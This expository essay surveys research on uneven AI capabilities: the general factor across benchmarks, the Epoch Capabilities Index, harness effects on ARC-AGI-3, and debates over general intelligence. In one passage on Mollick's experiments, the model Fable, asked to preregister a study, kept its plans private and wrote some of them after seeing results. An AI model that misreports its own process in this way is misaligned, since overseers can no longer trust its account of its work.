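Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that an agent has general intelligence only relative to a set of tasks, a distribution of how often each task comes up, a way of scoring them and a budget of resources such as computing time. He argues that no definition of generality can avoid choosing these.

He proves that the verdict depends on the distribution of tasks by taking one task that an agent does well and another that it does badly. The agent passes if only the first task ever comes up, and fails if only the second does. The proof is valid but doesn't show much, because nobody would test generality with a single task.

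Another of Majumdar's theorems is more relevant to real tests. Suppose an agent counts as general if it fails at most 10 per cent of tasks. If there is any task it can't do, a tester can make it miss that standard by making that task 11 per cent of the test. Majumdar says that arbitrarily small changes to the distribution are enough, but his theorem requires a change larger than the allowed failure rate. A small change is enough only if the agent is already near the limit. For example, if it fails 9 per cent of tasks, the tester needs to replace slightly more than 1 per cent of the test.

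He also proves that if a finite set of tasks can be weighted in any way, an agent's lowest possible average is its score on its worst task. By that standard no person is general, because everyone is very bad at some task.

Some comparisons still hold under many choices of baseline and weighting. Gemini 3 Pro has a lower jaggedness index than Gemini 2.5 Pro whether the mathematics baseline comes from competitors or from the invented figures for ordinary adults. It would also have the lower index if either test counted nine times as much as the other. But a third test could reverse the order. If both models were 3 standard deviations below people at driving, for example, the index would be 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro, because the newer model would have improved at everything except its worst subject.

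## The general factor across AI models

The jaggedness index compares one model with people. Researchers can also compare models with each other, treating each model as a test-taker and each benchmark as a test. They can then ask whether models that do well on one benchmark also do well on the others, as Spearman asked about schoolboys and their tests.

Ilić and Gignac (2024) took the test scores for *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They removed near-duplicates from an initial 3,862 models, leaving 591. The 12 tests covered common sense, reading, arithmetic, algebra and subjects such as law, medicine and history. All 66 correlations between pairs of tests were positive, with an average of 0.73, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 for mental tests in people. A single factor accounted for 66 per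 cent of the variation in scores. Ilić and Gignac had also expected four narrower factors but found only one, which combined reading and knowledge.

Later analyses produced similar results. Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh (2026), in *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities*, found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects benchmark results, compared how 17 benchmarks rank models. The median rank correlation between pairs of benchmarks was 0.73. It was 0.79 for benchmarks of the same type, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks of different types, although Epoch AI's notes on its method give these two figures the other way round. Some pairs had only five models in common.

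The correlations are higher in models than in people partly because a model can answer thousands of questions without fatigue, which reduces measurement error. When Ilić and Gignac used only their six shortest tests, the average correlation fell to 0.63, still well above the human figure.

### Whether the factor is weakening

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, David Krakauer asks whether the general factor changed as developers changed how they build models. He collected scores for 39 models released between 2019 and 2025, but more than half of the possible scores were missing. Only 19 models had results for all five main benchmarks, which test general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. Among these 19, the first principal component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in their scores.

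He then divided the models by release date, leaving out the science benchmark so that he could include 22 of them.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

Krakauer's explanation is that in the second period every company was training larger networks on more text, so models differed mainly in their size and how much text they were trained on. Companies then began to specialise, for example in code. From September 2024 they also released reasoning models, which work through a problem in many steps before answering.

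The last row is very weak evidence for this. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to confirm a split into two factors. They are also too few to show how strong a single factor is. Chance correlations are large with so few models, and four unrelated benchmarks would give a first component that explains about 60 per cent of the variance on average.

The earlier fall has better support. With all five benchmarks and seven models in each period, the first component's share fell from 92 per cent in the second period to 77 per cent in the third. Krakauer argues that the companies' models had really become less alike, because general progress has little time to affect the figures within a few months. But models released within a few months of each other also tend to cover a narrower range of ability, which lowers correlations. Correlations also fall when most models get close to full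 marks on a benchmark, because it no longer separates them.

Krakauer also thinks the general factor hides trade-offs. After he subtracted the first component from the scores, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, and the average was −0.24. He concludes that improving one ability weakens another. But the subtraction itself produces negative correlations. His five benchmarks contribute almost equally to the first component, so each model's five remainders must add up to about zero. A model with a positive remainder on one benchmark must have a negative one on another, and the average correlation has to be about −0.25. The individual correlations are more informative than the average. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with science, at 0.59, and school arithmetic with programming, at 0.53.

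### How the factor could arise without a general ability

The rival explanations of human g, such as Thomson's overlapping bonds, could also explain the general factor across AI models, and the way companies develop AI adds several more possible explanations.

The simplest explanation for the general factor is that newer models are better at everything. Suppose four models from one year score 20 or 30 on each of two tests, in all four combinations, and four later models score 70 or 80 in the same way. The correlation between the tests is zero within each group but 0.96 across all eight models. Epoch AI warns that its correlations are higher for benchmarks that cover many years of models. To allow for this, Krakauer removed the average improvement over time from each benchmark. The first component's share of the variance fell from 90 to 77 per cent, and all ten correlations stayed positive.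 Progress over time therefore explains some of the factor but probably not most of it.

Models also differ greatly in size, measured by their number of adjustable values, or parameters. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) argues that Ilić and Gignac's general factor is best explained as a proxy for size. Among 4,395 models that took 19 sets of reasoning problems, the average rank correlation between sets was 0.64. After Kearns allowed for size, it was 0.48, about the same as in people.

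An ordinary factor analysis of these scores produced one dominant factor, responsible for 72 per cent of the variation that the factors explained. Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size, produced three main factors, responsible for 41, 36 and 14 per cent. Kearns takes this as a sign that the dominant factor was illusory. But the preferred analysis also converts the scores to a different scale, and when the scores were converted without including size, the figures were 41, 37 and 14 per cent. The change of scale therefore seems to have split the dominant factor, with little contribution from size. All three factors also correlate with size, so there could be a general factor above them, as there was above Thurstone's primary abilities.

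The general factor could be real even if model size explained all of it. If making a network larger improves almost everything it does, then size is a general cause of ability, something researchers have looked for in people and not found. Ilić and Gignac found a correlation of 0.54 between size and the general factor, with the steepest gains below about 10 billion parameters. Size therefore matters a great deal, but it leaves most of the variation in the factor unexplained.

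A third explanation is that models learn from much of the same internet text. A developer who adds more of it usually adds text on law, medicine and history at once, so scores in all three can rise even if the model learns each subject separately. Many models on Hugging Face are also modified versions of other models. Ilić and Gignac removed models with similar names and the same number of parameters, so some closely related models with different names may have stayed in the sample.

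The benchmarks are also alike. Three of Ilić and Gignac's tests, all of factual knowledge, correlated with each other at 0.98 or 0.99, so they were almost the same test. None of the 12 tested spatial ability. However, the verbal parts of the Wechsler test correlate at only 0.55 to 0.60 in people, so similarity between tests doesn't fully explain the average correlation of 0.73. Models' scores on less typical tests can be nearly unrelated to their scores on ordinary benchmarks. Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models a picture version of Raven's matrices, a standard test of fluid intelligence in which people find the missing piece of a pattern. The scores correlated at only 0.09 with the models' benchmark averages.

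Finally, developers know which benchmarks customers and journalists look at, and can work on all of them. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possible worlds that would produce much the same benchmark scores. In the "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on seemingly unrelated tasks, so a developer who raises it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on each one because customers want them all.

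The difference should show when a company concentrates on some tasks and neglects others. Epoch AI ran a principal component analysis on a much more varied set of benchmarks than Krakauer's, and the first component captured about half of the variation. The second was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agent tasks, such as operating a computer, but weaker at vision and advanced mathematics. Epoch called this dimension "Claudiness" because the five highest-scoring models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, while the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

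The post treats Claudiness as weak evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic's focus on coding agents had not made its models exceptional at mathematics. The evidence does seem weak, since the second component could still be noise and Epoch AI had to estimate missing scores from similar models. A better test would be an unusual benchmark that no developer had prepared for. If the general factor predicted those scores too, the deep explanation would be more likely, but outsiders can't easily tell what is unusual for a model because they don't know what it saw in training.

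### Achievement or intelligence

Ilić and Gignac call their factor "artificial general ability", and leave open whether it reflects intelligence or only achievement. Achievement here means knowledge and skill already acquired, while intelligence requires solving new problems. Gignac and another psychologist, Szodorai, had argued that language models show more evidence of achievement than of intelligence, because of how developers build and train them. Students who have seen most of the exam questions before can get high marks in every subject, and if some are better prepared than others, the marks of the whole class would produce a strong general factor.

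Their tests could not settle the question because two of the three meant to measure fluid reasoning were largely school mathematics. They mention a stricter test that the psychologist Detterman proposed after IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Experts would write a new set of IQ tests, and in the harder version the programmers could not add data or methods to suit those tests. Chollet similarly advises using tasks that neither the system nor its developers have seen.

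Ilić and Gignac also distinguish how general ability is from how high it is. A general factor is found among people with low scores as well as among people with high scores, so one could also be found in a collection of very weak models. A factor that accounts for 66 or even 90 per cent of the variation therefore isn't evidence that any of the models is close to human ability.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

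If one dimension captures most of the differences between models, a single number should describe each model fairly well. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, explain the method, which uses this formula:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

- C is the model's capability.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty.
- α is how sharply the benchmark separates stronger models from weaker ones.
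- σ is the logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 per cent.

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. If α is 1, a model scores 88 per cent when its capability is 2 units above the benchmark's difficulty and 27 per cent when it is 1 unit below.

The formula lets researchers compare models that have never taken the same test. Suppose model A scores 88 per cent on an old benchmark and 27 per cent on a new one, and α is 1 for both. The new benchmark must be 3 units harder. Model B has taken neither, but it scores 73 per cent on another benchmark, which other models' results show to be as hard as the new one. That puts B 1 unit above the new benchmark and 2 units above A. In practice, a computer finds the values that best fit all the scores. Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks,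 about a fifth of the number they would have had if every model had taken every benchmark.

Ho and colleagues accept that one number can't fully capture a model's capabilities, and chose it for simplicity. The single number works well for most benchmarks with plenty of data, but the exceptions suggest some specialisation. Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and several did worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. A good fit isn't evidence for the deep world over the contingent one, because the formula would fit just as well if developers had improved each ability separately at the same pace.

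### What a unit of capability means

The index has no natural zero or unit, so a model that scores 75 is not half as capable as one that scores 150. In the original paper, zero was the difficulty of WinoGrande, a sentence-completion test, and GPT-5 scored about 2.7. Epoch AI later rescaled the index, and GPT-5 now scores 150.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the gaps between models have no fixed meaning. A rise in score from 27 to 88 per cent counts as 3 units only because Epoch AI chose the logistic curve. Other curves can fit the scores equally well and give different gaps. If each benchmark can have a curve of a different shape, the data determine only the order of the models. Likewise, the gap between IQs of 85 and 100 equals the gap between 130 and 145 only because psychologists constructed the scale to follow a bell curve.

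According to the essay, the choice of curve makes little difference overall, since the index correlates at about 0.97 with a simple ranking of the models. A larger concern, also according to the essay, is that people design benchmarks to distinguish between the models of the day. If AI progress slowed but each new benchmark also covered a narrower range of ability, the index could keep rising at the same rate. Researchers can detect this mathematically only by assuming that every benchmark has the same shape of curve.

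The choice of scale can also make the same progress look steady or explosive. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year on their original scale, roughly in a straight line. By their conversion, a gain of 0.55 units makes a model's time horizon 7.6 times as long. The time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate. Neither scale is the true one, so neither can show by itself whether capability is accelerating. But the choice of scale doesn't affect the finding that models which do better on one benchmark usually do better on others, because that depends only on the models' order.

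### Adding people to the scale

The index works much less well when people take the tests alongside the models. Most people get nearly everything right on the visual puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and do little better than guessing on graduate-level science questions, while many models do the opposite. A single score for each test-taker cannot account for these results, because the formula predicts that whichever has the higher score will do better on every benchmark.

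In 2026, researchers extended the index to nine groups of people, from average adults to committees of experts. To put everyone on one scale, they had to leave out eight benchmarks that people find easy. They then restored these benchmarks and used four scales instead of one. The resulting scales roughly matched abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long tasks such as programming projects, and older question-and-answer tests. By late August, shortly before Astra's release, the best models were above every human group in scientific knowledge and about level with skilled non-specialists on long tasks. On abstract puzzles, they had probably passed average adults but were still behind experts.

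These placements are uncertain because only 6 per cent of the possible scores were available. Without extra assumptions, such as experts being at least as good as average adults on every scale, repeated runs of the analysis gave different scales. Even with these assumptions, four of the ten runs put the best models below average adults on abstract puzzles. The lead in scientific knowledge may also come more from remembering facts across a whole field than from being able to do science. But more than one scale is needed regardless of these details, because people and models do well on different benchmarks.

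A strong general factor across models can therefore exist even if every model's abilities are very uneven compared with a human's. These scores are invented.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Driving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60 | 65 | 5 |
| Model B | 75 | 80 | 10 |
| Model C | 90 | 95 | 15 |
| Typical adult | 30 | 10 | 90 |

Among the three models, every correlation is 1 and a single factor accounts for all the variation. Yet each model is far better than the adult at mathematics and coding and far worse at driving. Adding the adult to the group changes the correlation between mathematics and driving from 1 to −0.83.

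Haznitrama and colleagues found both a strong factor and this kind of mismatch. In one of their tests, the player opens boxes to find hidden tokens and should avoid boxes that can no longer contain one. The 11 people who took it mainly had trouble remembering which boxes they had opened, and were nearly perfect when they could see a record of their moves. The models always had the full record, but several scored close to zero on the hard picture version. Of the ten models, only GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro tended to do badly on the same tests and versions as people did.

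## Where current AI systems are strong and weak

People who use an AI system at work have to guess which tasks it will do well. In 2023, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues measured the effect of wrong guesses by randomly assigning 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group to work without AI, with OpenAI's GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short overview of how to write prompts.

Harvard Business School's *Back to the Beginnings of AI at Work* (2026) describes the two kinds of assignment. In one, consultants came up with ideas for a new product and wrote plans for selling it. Those with GPT-4 completed 12.2 per cent more of the tasks, worked about 25 per cent faster and produced work that graders rated about 32 per cent higher. Consultants who started in the weaker half improved by 31 per cent, and those in the stronger half by 11 per cent.

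The other assignment was a brand strategy case, which required consultants to combine a spreadsheet with clues in interview notes. Of the consultants working without AI, 84.5 per cent got it right, compared with 70.6 per cent of those with GPT-4 and 60 per cent of those with GPT-4 and the overview. GPT-4 processed the numbers correctly but missed an important point in the interviews, and the consultants tended to trust its analysis.

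Dell'Acqua and colleagues called the boundary between tasks that AI can do well and tasks that it can't a "jagged technological frontier". Two tasks can look equally hard to a person and still fall on opposite sides of it, with no indication of which side each is on.

The researchers chose the brand case because GPT-4 got it wrong, so it shows how much harm GPT-4 could do where it failed, but not how often it failed. Ethan Mollick, one of the researchers, wrote in *centaurs and cyborgs* on One Useful Thing that finding such a task wasn't easy. Tasks like this are even harder to find for later models.

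### ARC-AGI-3 and the harness

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments that people can solve in full, shows how fast an AI weakness can shrink. The best AI score was 0.50 per cent when the benchmark was released in March 2026, according to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it. Claude Opus 5 scored 30 per cent in July, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September. Developers knew about the benchmark from March, so practice on similar puzzles may explain some of the gain.

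Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard harness. On the same day it scored 99.9 per cent with another harness, which used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text a model can take into account at one time. During a long game, the record of moves and results can become too long for the context, so the harness has to keep some parts, summarise others and drop the rest.

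Both runs used the same model, Astra, so the 37-point difference must come from the harness or from how well the model works with it. Astra may have been able to solve most of the puzzles in both runs, but lost track of what it had discovered in the lower-scoring one. If so, the lower score understates its reasoning but correctly shows that it can't manage its own notes.

Which score to use depends on the question. A company choosing software should look at the score achieved with the best harness available to it, while a researcher comparing models needs to test them all with the same harness.

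### Engineering and judgement

Research questions, unlike puzzles, often have no definite solution. In July 2026, Kirgis and colleagues reported two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 agents, AI systems that carry out work using software tools, unpublished research questions from papers for NeurIPS, an AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. This is limited evidence, because there were only two projects and the judges had already answered the same questions in their own way.

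Replicating published work is a more limited task because the question and method are already set. *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) gave agents 60 minutes and one graphics processor to replicate each paper. Claude Opus 4.8 did better than GPT-5.5, but every agent did worse on more recent papers. The researchers suggest that the training data contain less about newer papers, and that newer experiments use more computing power, which makes them harder to scale down. Only the first explanation is about a gap in the models' knowledge. Papers about language models were among the hardest, perhaps because many of them are recent and take a lot of computing power to replicate.

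Mollick gave a newer model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, a wider range of work. He described the results in November 2026 in his newsletter, One Useful Thing.

| Task | What Fable did | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Turn a tiny keyboard into a games console | Worked out how to control the keys from the code of two apps, and wrote six games at the first attempt | No fault reported |
| Start a business | Screened 22 ideas, then read agendas from 201 local governments to find projects that equipment sellers could bid for | Mollick stopped it before it had to run the business |
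| Recreate a literature course that W. H. Auden taught in 1941 | Covered all 35 major works, with no major errors that Mollick could find | The first version was joyless and the second childish |
| Do original economic research | Estimated that company registrations rose about 17 per cent when Colorado cut its fee from $50 to $1 | The paper ran to 182 pages |

Mollick thinks the remaining gaps are harder to describe because they are no longer simple errors or invented facts. On the Auden course, Fable also explained the rhythm and wording of poems without taking into account what Auden had said about them. It fixed each problem within minutes once Mollick pointed it out, but hadn't found any of them itself.

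One of the faults does look like a simple error. Mollick had asked Fable to preregister its economic study, which means publicly recording the hypothesis and methods before seeing the results. Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had results.

The paper grew so long because Fable answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Models have shown a slightly similar habit in a much simpler test. Psychologists call switching to a new rule *set-shifting*, and *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) measured how agents changed their choice of tools when the rule changed. When the new rule required an unfamiliar group of tools, Claude Opus 4.8 used that group but added others, so the right group's share averaged only 0.34. When an earlier rule returned, the share averaged 0.97. These averages come from six runs. GPT-5.5 also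 added unnecessary tools after a switch to an unfamiliar rule.

Mollick's account is one person's experience with tasks he chose, and nobody else did the same tasks for comparison. He also wonders whether he caused some of the faults in the Auden course by not saying what he wanted. But he teaches entrepreneurship, which gives some weight to his opinion that the business plan would have impressed him if a team of MBA students had written it.

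### Gaps in the training data

In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) argue that AI improves fastest where developers have plenty of training data and good ways to measure success, and slowly where they have little of either. A small experiment with a sliding puzzle shows how missing data can produce a very strange mix of strengths and weaknesses.

The 15 puzzle has 15 numbered tiles in a four-by-four grid with one empty square. The player slides tiles into the empty square until they are in order. Bhatia (2026), in *How a Simple Puzzle Reveals the Jagged Edge of AI’s Abilities*, trained a small language model to solve it in three steps:

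1. He had an ordinary program solve a million randomly scrambled boards.
2. He wrote out each solution as a string of symbols, with 16 for the starting board, one for each tile moved and one to mark the end.
3. He trained the model to predict the next symbol, just as developers train larger models to predict the next word.

The model then solved 2,998 of 3,000 new boards. On 2,996 of them it made the same moves as the program would have made. It can't have memorised the answers, because the puzzle has more than ten trillion arrangements and the model had seen only a million.

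Bhatia next gave the model a board that was one move from being finished. It made a few wrong moves and then tried to move a tile that couldn't move. When he gave it a finished board, it did much the same instead of stopping. It had given its first wrong moves a probability of more than 97 per cent, so it wasn't guessing.

The model failed because random boards are almost never easy. Only about one in three million can be solved in 20 moves or fewer, so a million random boards probably won't include any. Every solution in the model's training ended with a nearly finished board, but that board always came after a list of moves, and the model had never had to start from one. A person who could solve the puzzle from a scrambled board would have no trouble making just the last move.

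Large language models train on far more varied material than the puzzle model, so the experiment doesn't prove that their failures have the same cause. The car wash question could be a similar case if most text about 50-metre trips concerns errands that don't need a car. Adding easy boards to the training data would presumably fix the puzzle model, but with a general model, somebody first has to find out what is missing from its training data.

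Missing data would matter less if models were better at applying what they learned to new situations. In an essay in The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and calling this a fundamental problem. If he is right, developers have to supply examples of many things that a person could work out.

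### Practice that a program can mark

Developers can also improve a model through reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program marks them, and training adjusts the model to make the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. This works well when a program can mark attempts quickly and reliably, for example by comparing a number with the correct answer or running code against a set of tests.

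No simple program can check whether a website about poetry is joyless or whether a paper needs cutting by half. Developers also ask workers to choose the best of several answers, but this is slower than using a program, and people disagree. This difference in how easily work can be checked could explain why models are so strong at mathematics and programming, and why Fable's faults were mostly of taste and judgement.

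Mineault and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning has concentrated on deduction, in which a conclusion follows from what is already known. Scientists also need to think of new explanations for what they observe. Examples of people doing this are rare, and the records usually contain the finished explanation without the thinking that led to it.

### Memory and continued learning

A model's parameters normally stay fixed after training. The model can use whatever is in its context, but it loses anything it worked out from that text once the text is removed. The software running the model can save notes and put them back in the context later, but this is more like giving someone a diary than teaching them a skill.

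People keep learning from experience. Mineault and colleagues point out that teenagers learn to drive in about a dozen hours, whereas changing what a model knows usually means retraining it on a huge amount of data. In the parking-lot driving test, a model could use a lesson from a failed attempt only if that lesson was still in its context.

Better harnesses may solve part of this problem, as Astra's second score on ARC-AGI-3 suggests. But notes help most with things people can put into words, and much of what a driver or an editor learns is hard to write down.

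### Abilities that benchmarks miss

Developers are less likely to fix a weakness that their tests don't reveal. Mineault and colleagues examined the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when they released Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. Nearly all of them tested abilities on which AI had already made some progress, such as planning and logical reasoning. Very few tested the ability to change strategy, understand other people, monitor one's own work or learn over a long period. The clearest exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which consists of puzzles with unfamiliar rules, and a benchmark of customer service conversations.

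The survey gives only a rough picture, because GPT-5.2 did the classification and companies may run tests they don't publish. It also predates ARC-AGI-3.

A benchmark score can also misrepresent the ability it is supposed to measure. Mitchell describes a neural network that was very accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from harmless ones. It relied partly on rulers, which appeared more often in the photographs of malignant lesions. Someone who saw only its score would have expected it to do just as well on photographs without rulers.

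Mineault and colleagues want to fill the gaps by training models on records of how people think, including eye movements, brain activity and people's spoken descriptions while solving problems. They suggest collecting about 500 hours of data before deciding whether to collect much more. Their explanation for uneven abilities could be right even if this remedy fails, because brain recordings might not contain the missing information in a form models can use.

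### Weak spots that users can't see

An uneven AI system would cause much less trouble if people knew where it was weak. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) shows why good average performance doesn't make up for not knowing where those weaknesses are. Gans imagines tasks arranged along a line and a system that has the right answers only at certain points. Everywhere else, the system estimates the answer from the nearest points on either side.

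He compares this to a bridge. The pylons are the tasks the model knows, and the planks between them sag more when the span is longer. Suppose spans of 2 metres alternate with spans of 8 metres. The average span is 5 metres, but 80 per cent of the walk across is on the long ones, so the span underfoot averages 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. Someone who can tolerate an average of at most 6 metres would wrongly decide to cross if they relied on the figure of 5.

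In the mathematical version, the user's payoff for each task is:

payoff = 1 − error ÷ q

- The error is the model's expected squared error. At a distance d from one end of a gap of length X, it is d(X − d)/X, which is largest in the middle. Its average over the gap is X/6.
- q is higher when mistakes matter less or are easier to catch.
- Doing the task without AI has a payoff of 0.

A limit of 6 metres corresponds to a q of 1. The table applies the formula to the original bridge and to one with twice as many pylons.

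| | Spans of 2 and 8 metres | Spans of 1 and 4 metres |
|---|---|---|
| Average span | 5 metres | 2.5 metres |
| Average span underfoot | 6.8 metres | 3.4 metres |
| Share of the distance on longer spans | 80% | 80% |
| Average payoff from using AI for everything | −0.13 | 0.43 |
| Average payoff for someone who can see the spans | 0.13 | 0.43 |

In the first example, a user who can't tell which tasks the AI is reliable on is better off not using it at all. A user who can tell gains by using it only for the fifth of tasks where it is reliable enough. In the second example, the AI is reliable enough to use for every task, so being able to tell makes no difference.

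In the full model, the AI's known points are scattered at random, with an average of λ points per unit of length. The gaps between them average 1/λ in length, but the gap containing a given task is twice as long on average. The average error is 1/(3λ), so using the AI for everything is worthwhile only if q is at least that large. When q equals 1/(3λ), using the AI for everything gains nothing on average, but by Gans's formula, someone who could see the likely error for each task before deciding whether to use it would gain about 0.34 per task.

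The consultants with the brand case were like the user who can't see the spans. People can learn from experience where a model is reliable, but Gans shows that they learn slowly when tasks differ in many ways. A new model may also have different weak spots, so some of that experience can go out of date.

Gans also concludes that making models larger reduces errors but leaves their relative unevenness the same. This follows almost directly from his assumption that extra knowledge arrives at random points. Developers, however, collect data on the tasks their customers bring, which should shorten the gaps around common tasks but could leave long gaps around unusual ones. Gans accepts that some regions would stay hard if knowledge were denser in some places than in others. His argument about the value of knowing where a model is weak doesn't depend on knowledge arriving at random.

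### Smoother profiles or harder gaps

AI systems' scores on a fixed list of tasks have mostly become more even. The best model now scores close to people on SimpleBench's everyday questions, and scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from almost zero to more than half in six months. The jaggedness index also fell between two Gemini models, although only on two tests. Some of this change is automatic, because a model that already has full marks on one test can improve only on the others.

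But the list changes. Researchers stop using tests that every model passes and look for ones that models fail, just as the consultants' employer did with the brand case. The latest tests would therefore make models look uneven even if they had improved equally at everything.

Measuring performance by the length of the tasks a system can complete avoids some of this problem. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimates this length, called the time horizon, for software tasks. Mineault and colleagues report that the horizon for a 50 per cent success rate rose from 4 minutes for GPT-4 to 16 hours for Claude Mythos, a factor of 240. METR considers its current tasks too short to measure horizons beyond 16 hours reliably.

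A model's 50 per cent horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length it completes 80 per cent of the time. If a model were equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute of a task, its 80 per cent horizon would be about 0.32 of its 50 per cent horizon. The ratio was close to that for models before GPT-4, but has been about 0.2 from GPT-4 to Mythos. At that ratio, a model with a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would have an 80 per cent horizon of only about three hours. Models can do much longer tasks than they could in 2023, but relative to their 50 per cent horizon, their success still falls with task length as it did then.

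The human ratio is about 0.04. Mineault and colleagues take the difference as a sign that people are better at noticing and correcting their mistakes during a long task. That may be true, but the ratio would also be low if nobody recovered from mistakes and some people found a task easy while others found it impossible at any length.

Some evidence that stronger models are more uneven is weaker than it looks. In *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity*, Mathur, Boscoboinik and colleagues (2026) gave 155 scientific questions to 19 models, the newest from 2025, and counted how many different ideas each model produced per question before one was incoherent or repetitive. Stronger models produced more ideas, but their counts varied more from question to question. The counts would vary more even if each model were equally good at every question. A model with a 1 in 36 chance of failing at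 each idea, whatever the question, would produce 35 ideas on average, with a standard deviation of about 35. A model with a 1 in 11 chance would average 10, with a standard deviation of about 10.

Current models are strong in different subjects. Gemini 2.5 Pro did well in the physics of solids and liquids, for example, while a Claude model did best in neuroscience. Combinations of models outperformed any single one. A harness that sends each task to a suitable model could therefore perform more evenly across subjects than any of the models it uses, provided it can identify the right one.

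On the balance of evidence, simple gaps are closing while others appear in work that is longer and harder to check. The parking-lot driving test is an exception, since most adults would find it easy. The newer gaps are also harder for users to find. Anyone can see within seconds that walking to a car wash won't get the car clean, but when Mollick wrote about Fable's 182-page paper, nobody, including him, had fully checked its results.

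## Whether an uneven system can be generally intelligent

Astra gets almost full marks on a test of research mathematics, but it needed two attempts to drive slowly around some cones. People who deny that such a system has general intelligence often argue like this:

1. A generally intelligent system must be competent at what ordinary people find easy.
2. Current AI systems are incompetent at some of it.
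3. Current AI systems are therefore not generally intelligent.

AI systems still fail at some easy things, although the examples keep changing. Before Astra's release, Todd's *Do we already have AGI?* listed things that AI did worse than almost all humans, including simple web navigation, organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom, and running a vending machine while someone tries to cheat it. Web navigation is now a weaker example, because Astra scored 72.6 per cent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Driving is a better example, because three of the four leading models never finished the parking-lot course, even though it didn't require hands or feet.

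The claim that general intelligence requires competence at easy things is more doubtful. If it means all easy things, it excludes many people. The neurologist Oliver Sacks had great difficulty recognising faces, sometimes including his own in a mirror, and nobody concluded that he lacked general intelligence. If the claim means most easy things, a few failures don't show that a system lacks general intelligence. Somebody would have to count its successes and failures, and there is no agreed list of easy tasks.

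The argument could still succeed if some failures matter much more than others. Critics would then have to show that the failures they point to are among the ones that matter more.

### Strange intelligence

The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, think that arguments of this kind wrongly assume a single scale of intelligence. On such a scale, a mistake that no human would make could show that a machine was far less intelligent than us. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and call it more general when it covers a wider range of goals and environments. Because there are a vast number of both, any formula for combining them into one score is partly arbitrary, and equally plausible formulas could give the same system very different scores.

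Chilson and Schwitzgebel call human intelligence "familiar" and AI "strange". A strange intelligence has a pattern of strengths and weaknesses unlike ours, and can make surprising errors even in subjects where it is better than people. For example, changes to a picture that are too small for people to see can make an image-recognition program label it as something completely different. A 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, which Chilson and Schwitzgebel cite, found that the programs were responding consistently to real patterns in the data that people can't see. This counts against critics who have taken such mistakes as proof that the programs understand nothing. People have blind spots too, such as the Müller-Lyer illusion, but nobody takes these as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

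People who do well on IQ tests tend to do well at other things, but this is a fact about humans. A language model's high IQ score doesn't show that it can handle as wide a range of situations as a person with the same score.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel are right that a single odd error or high score is weak evidence about whether a system is generally intelligent. Their case against any single scale of intelligence is less convincing where it relies on Howard Gardner's claim that different intellectual skills correlate poorly in humans, since scores on most mental tests correlate quite well. Also, if one system does better than another at everything, it ranks higher however the skills are weighted.

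Failures still matter in their view. They say only that odd errors "on their own" do not show a lack of general intelligence. A system that failed at a large share of ordinary goals would be less general by their definition, no matter how strange its mind was.

### Gaps that hold back everything else

Some missing abilities rule out more goals than others. Suppose that, of 100 jobs, 2 require a sense of rhythm and 80 require remembering what happened yesterday. A system that lacked only a sense of rhythm could do 98 of the jobs, while one that lacked only memory of yesterday could do 20. Yet a list of scores for each ability would show a single zero for either system.

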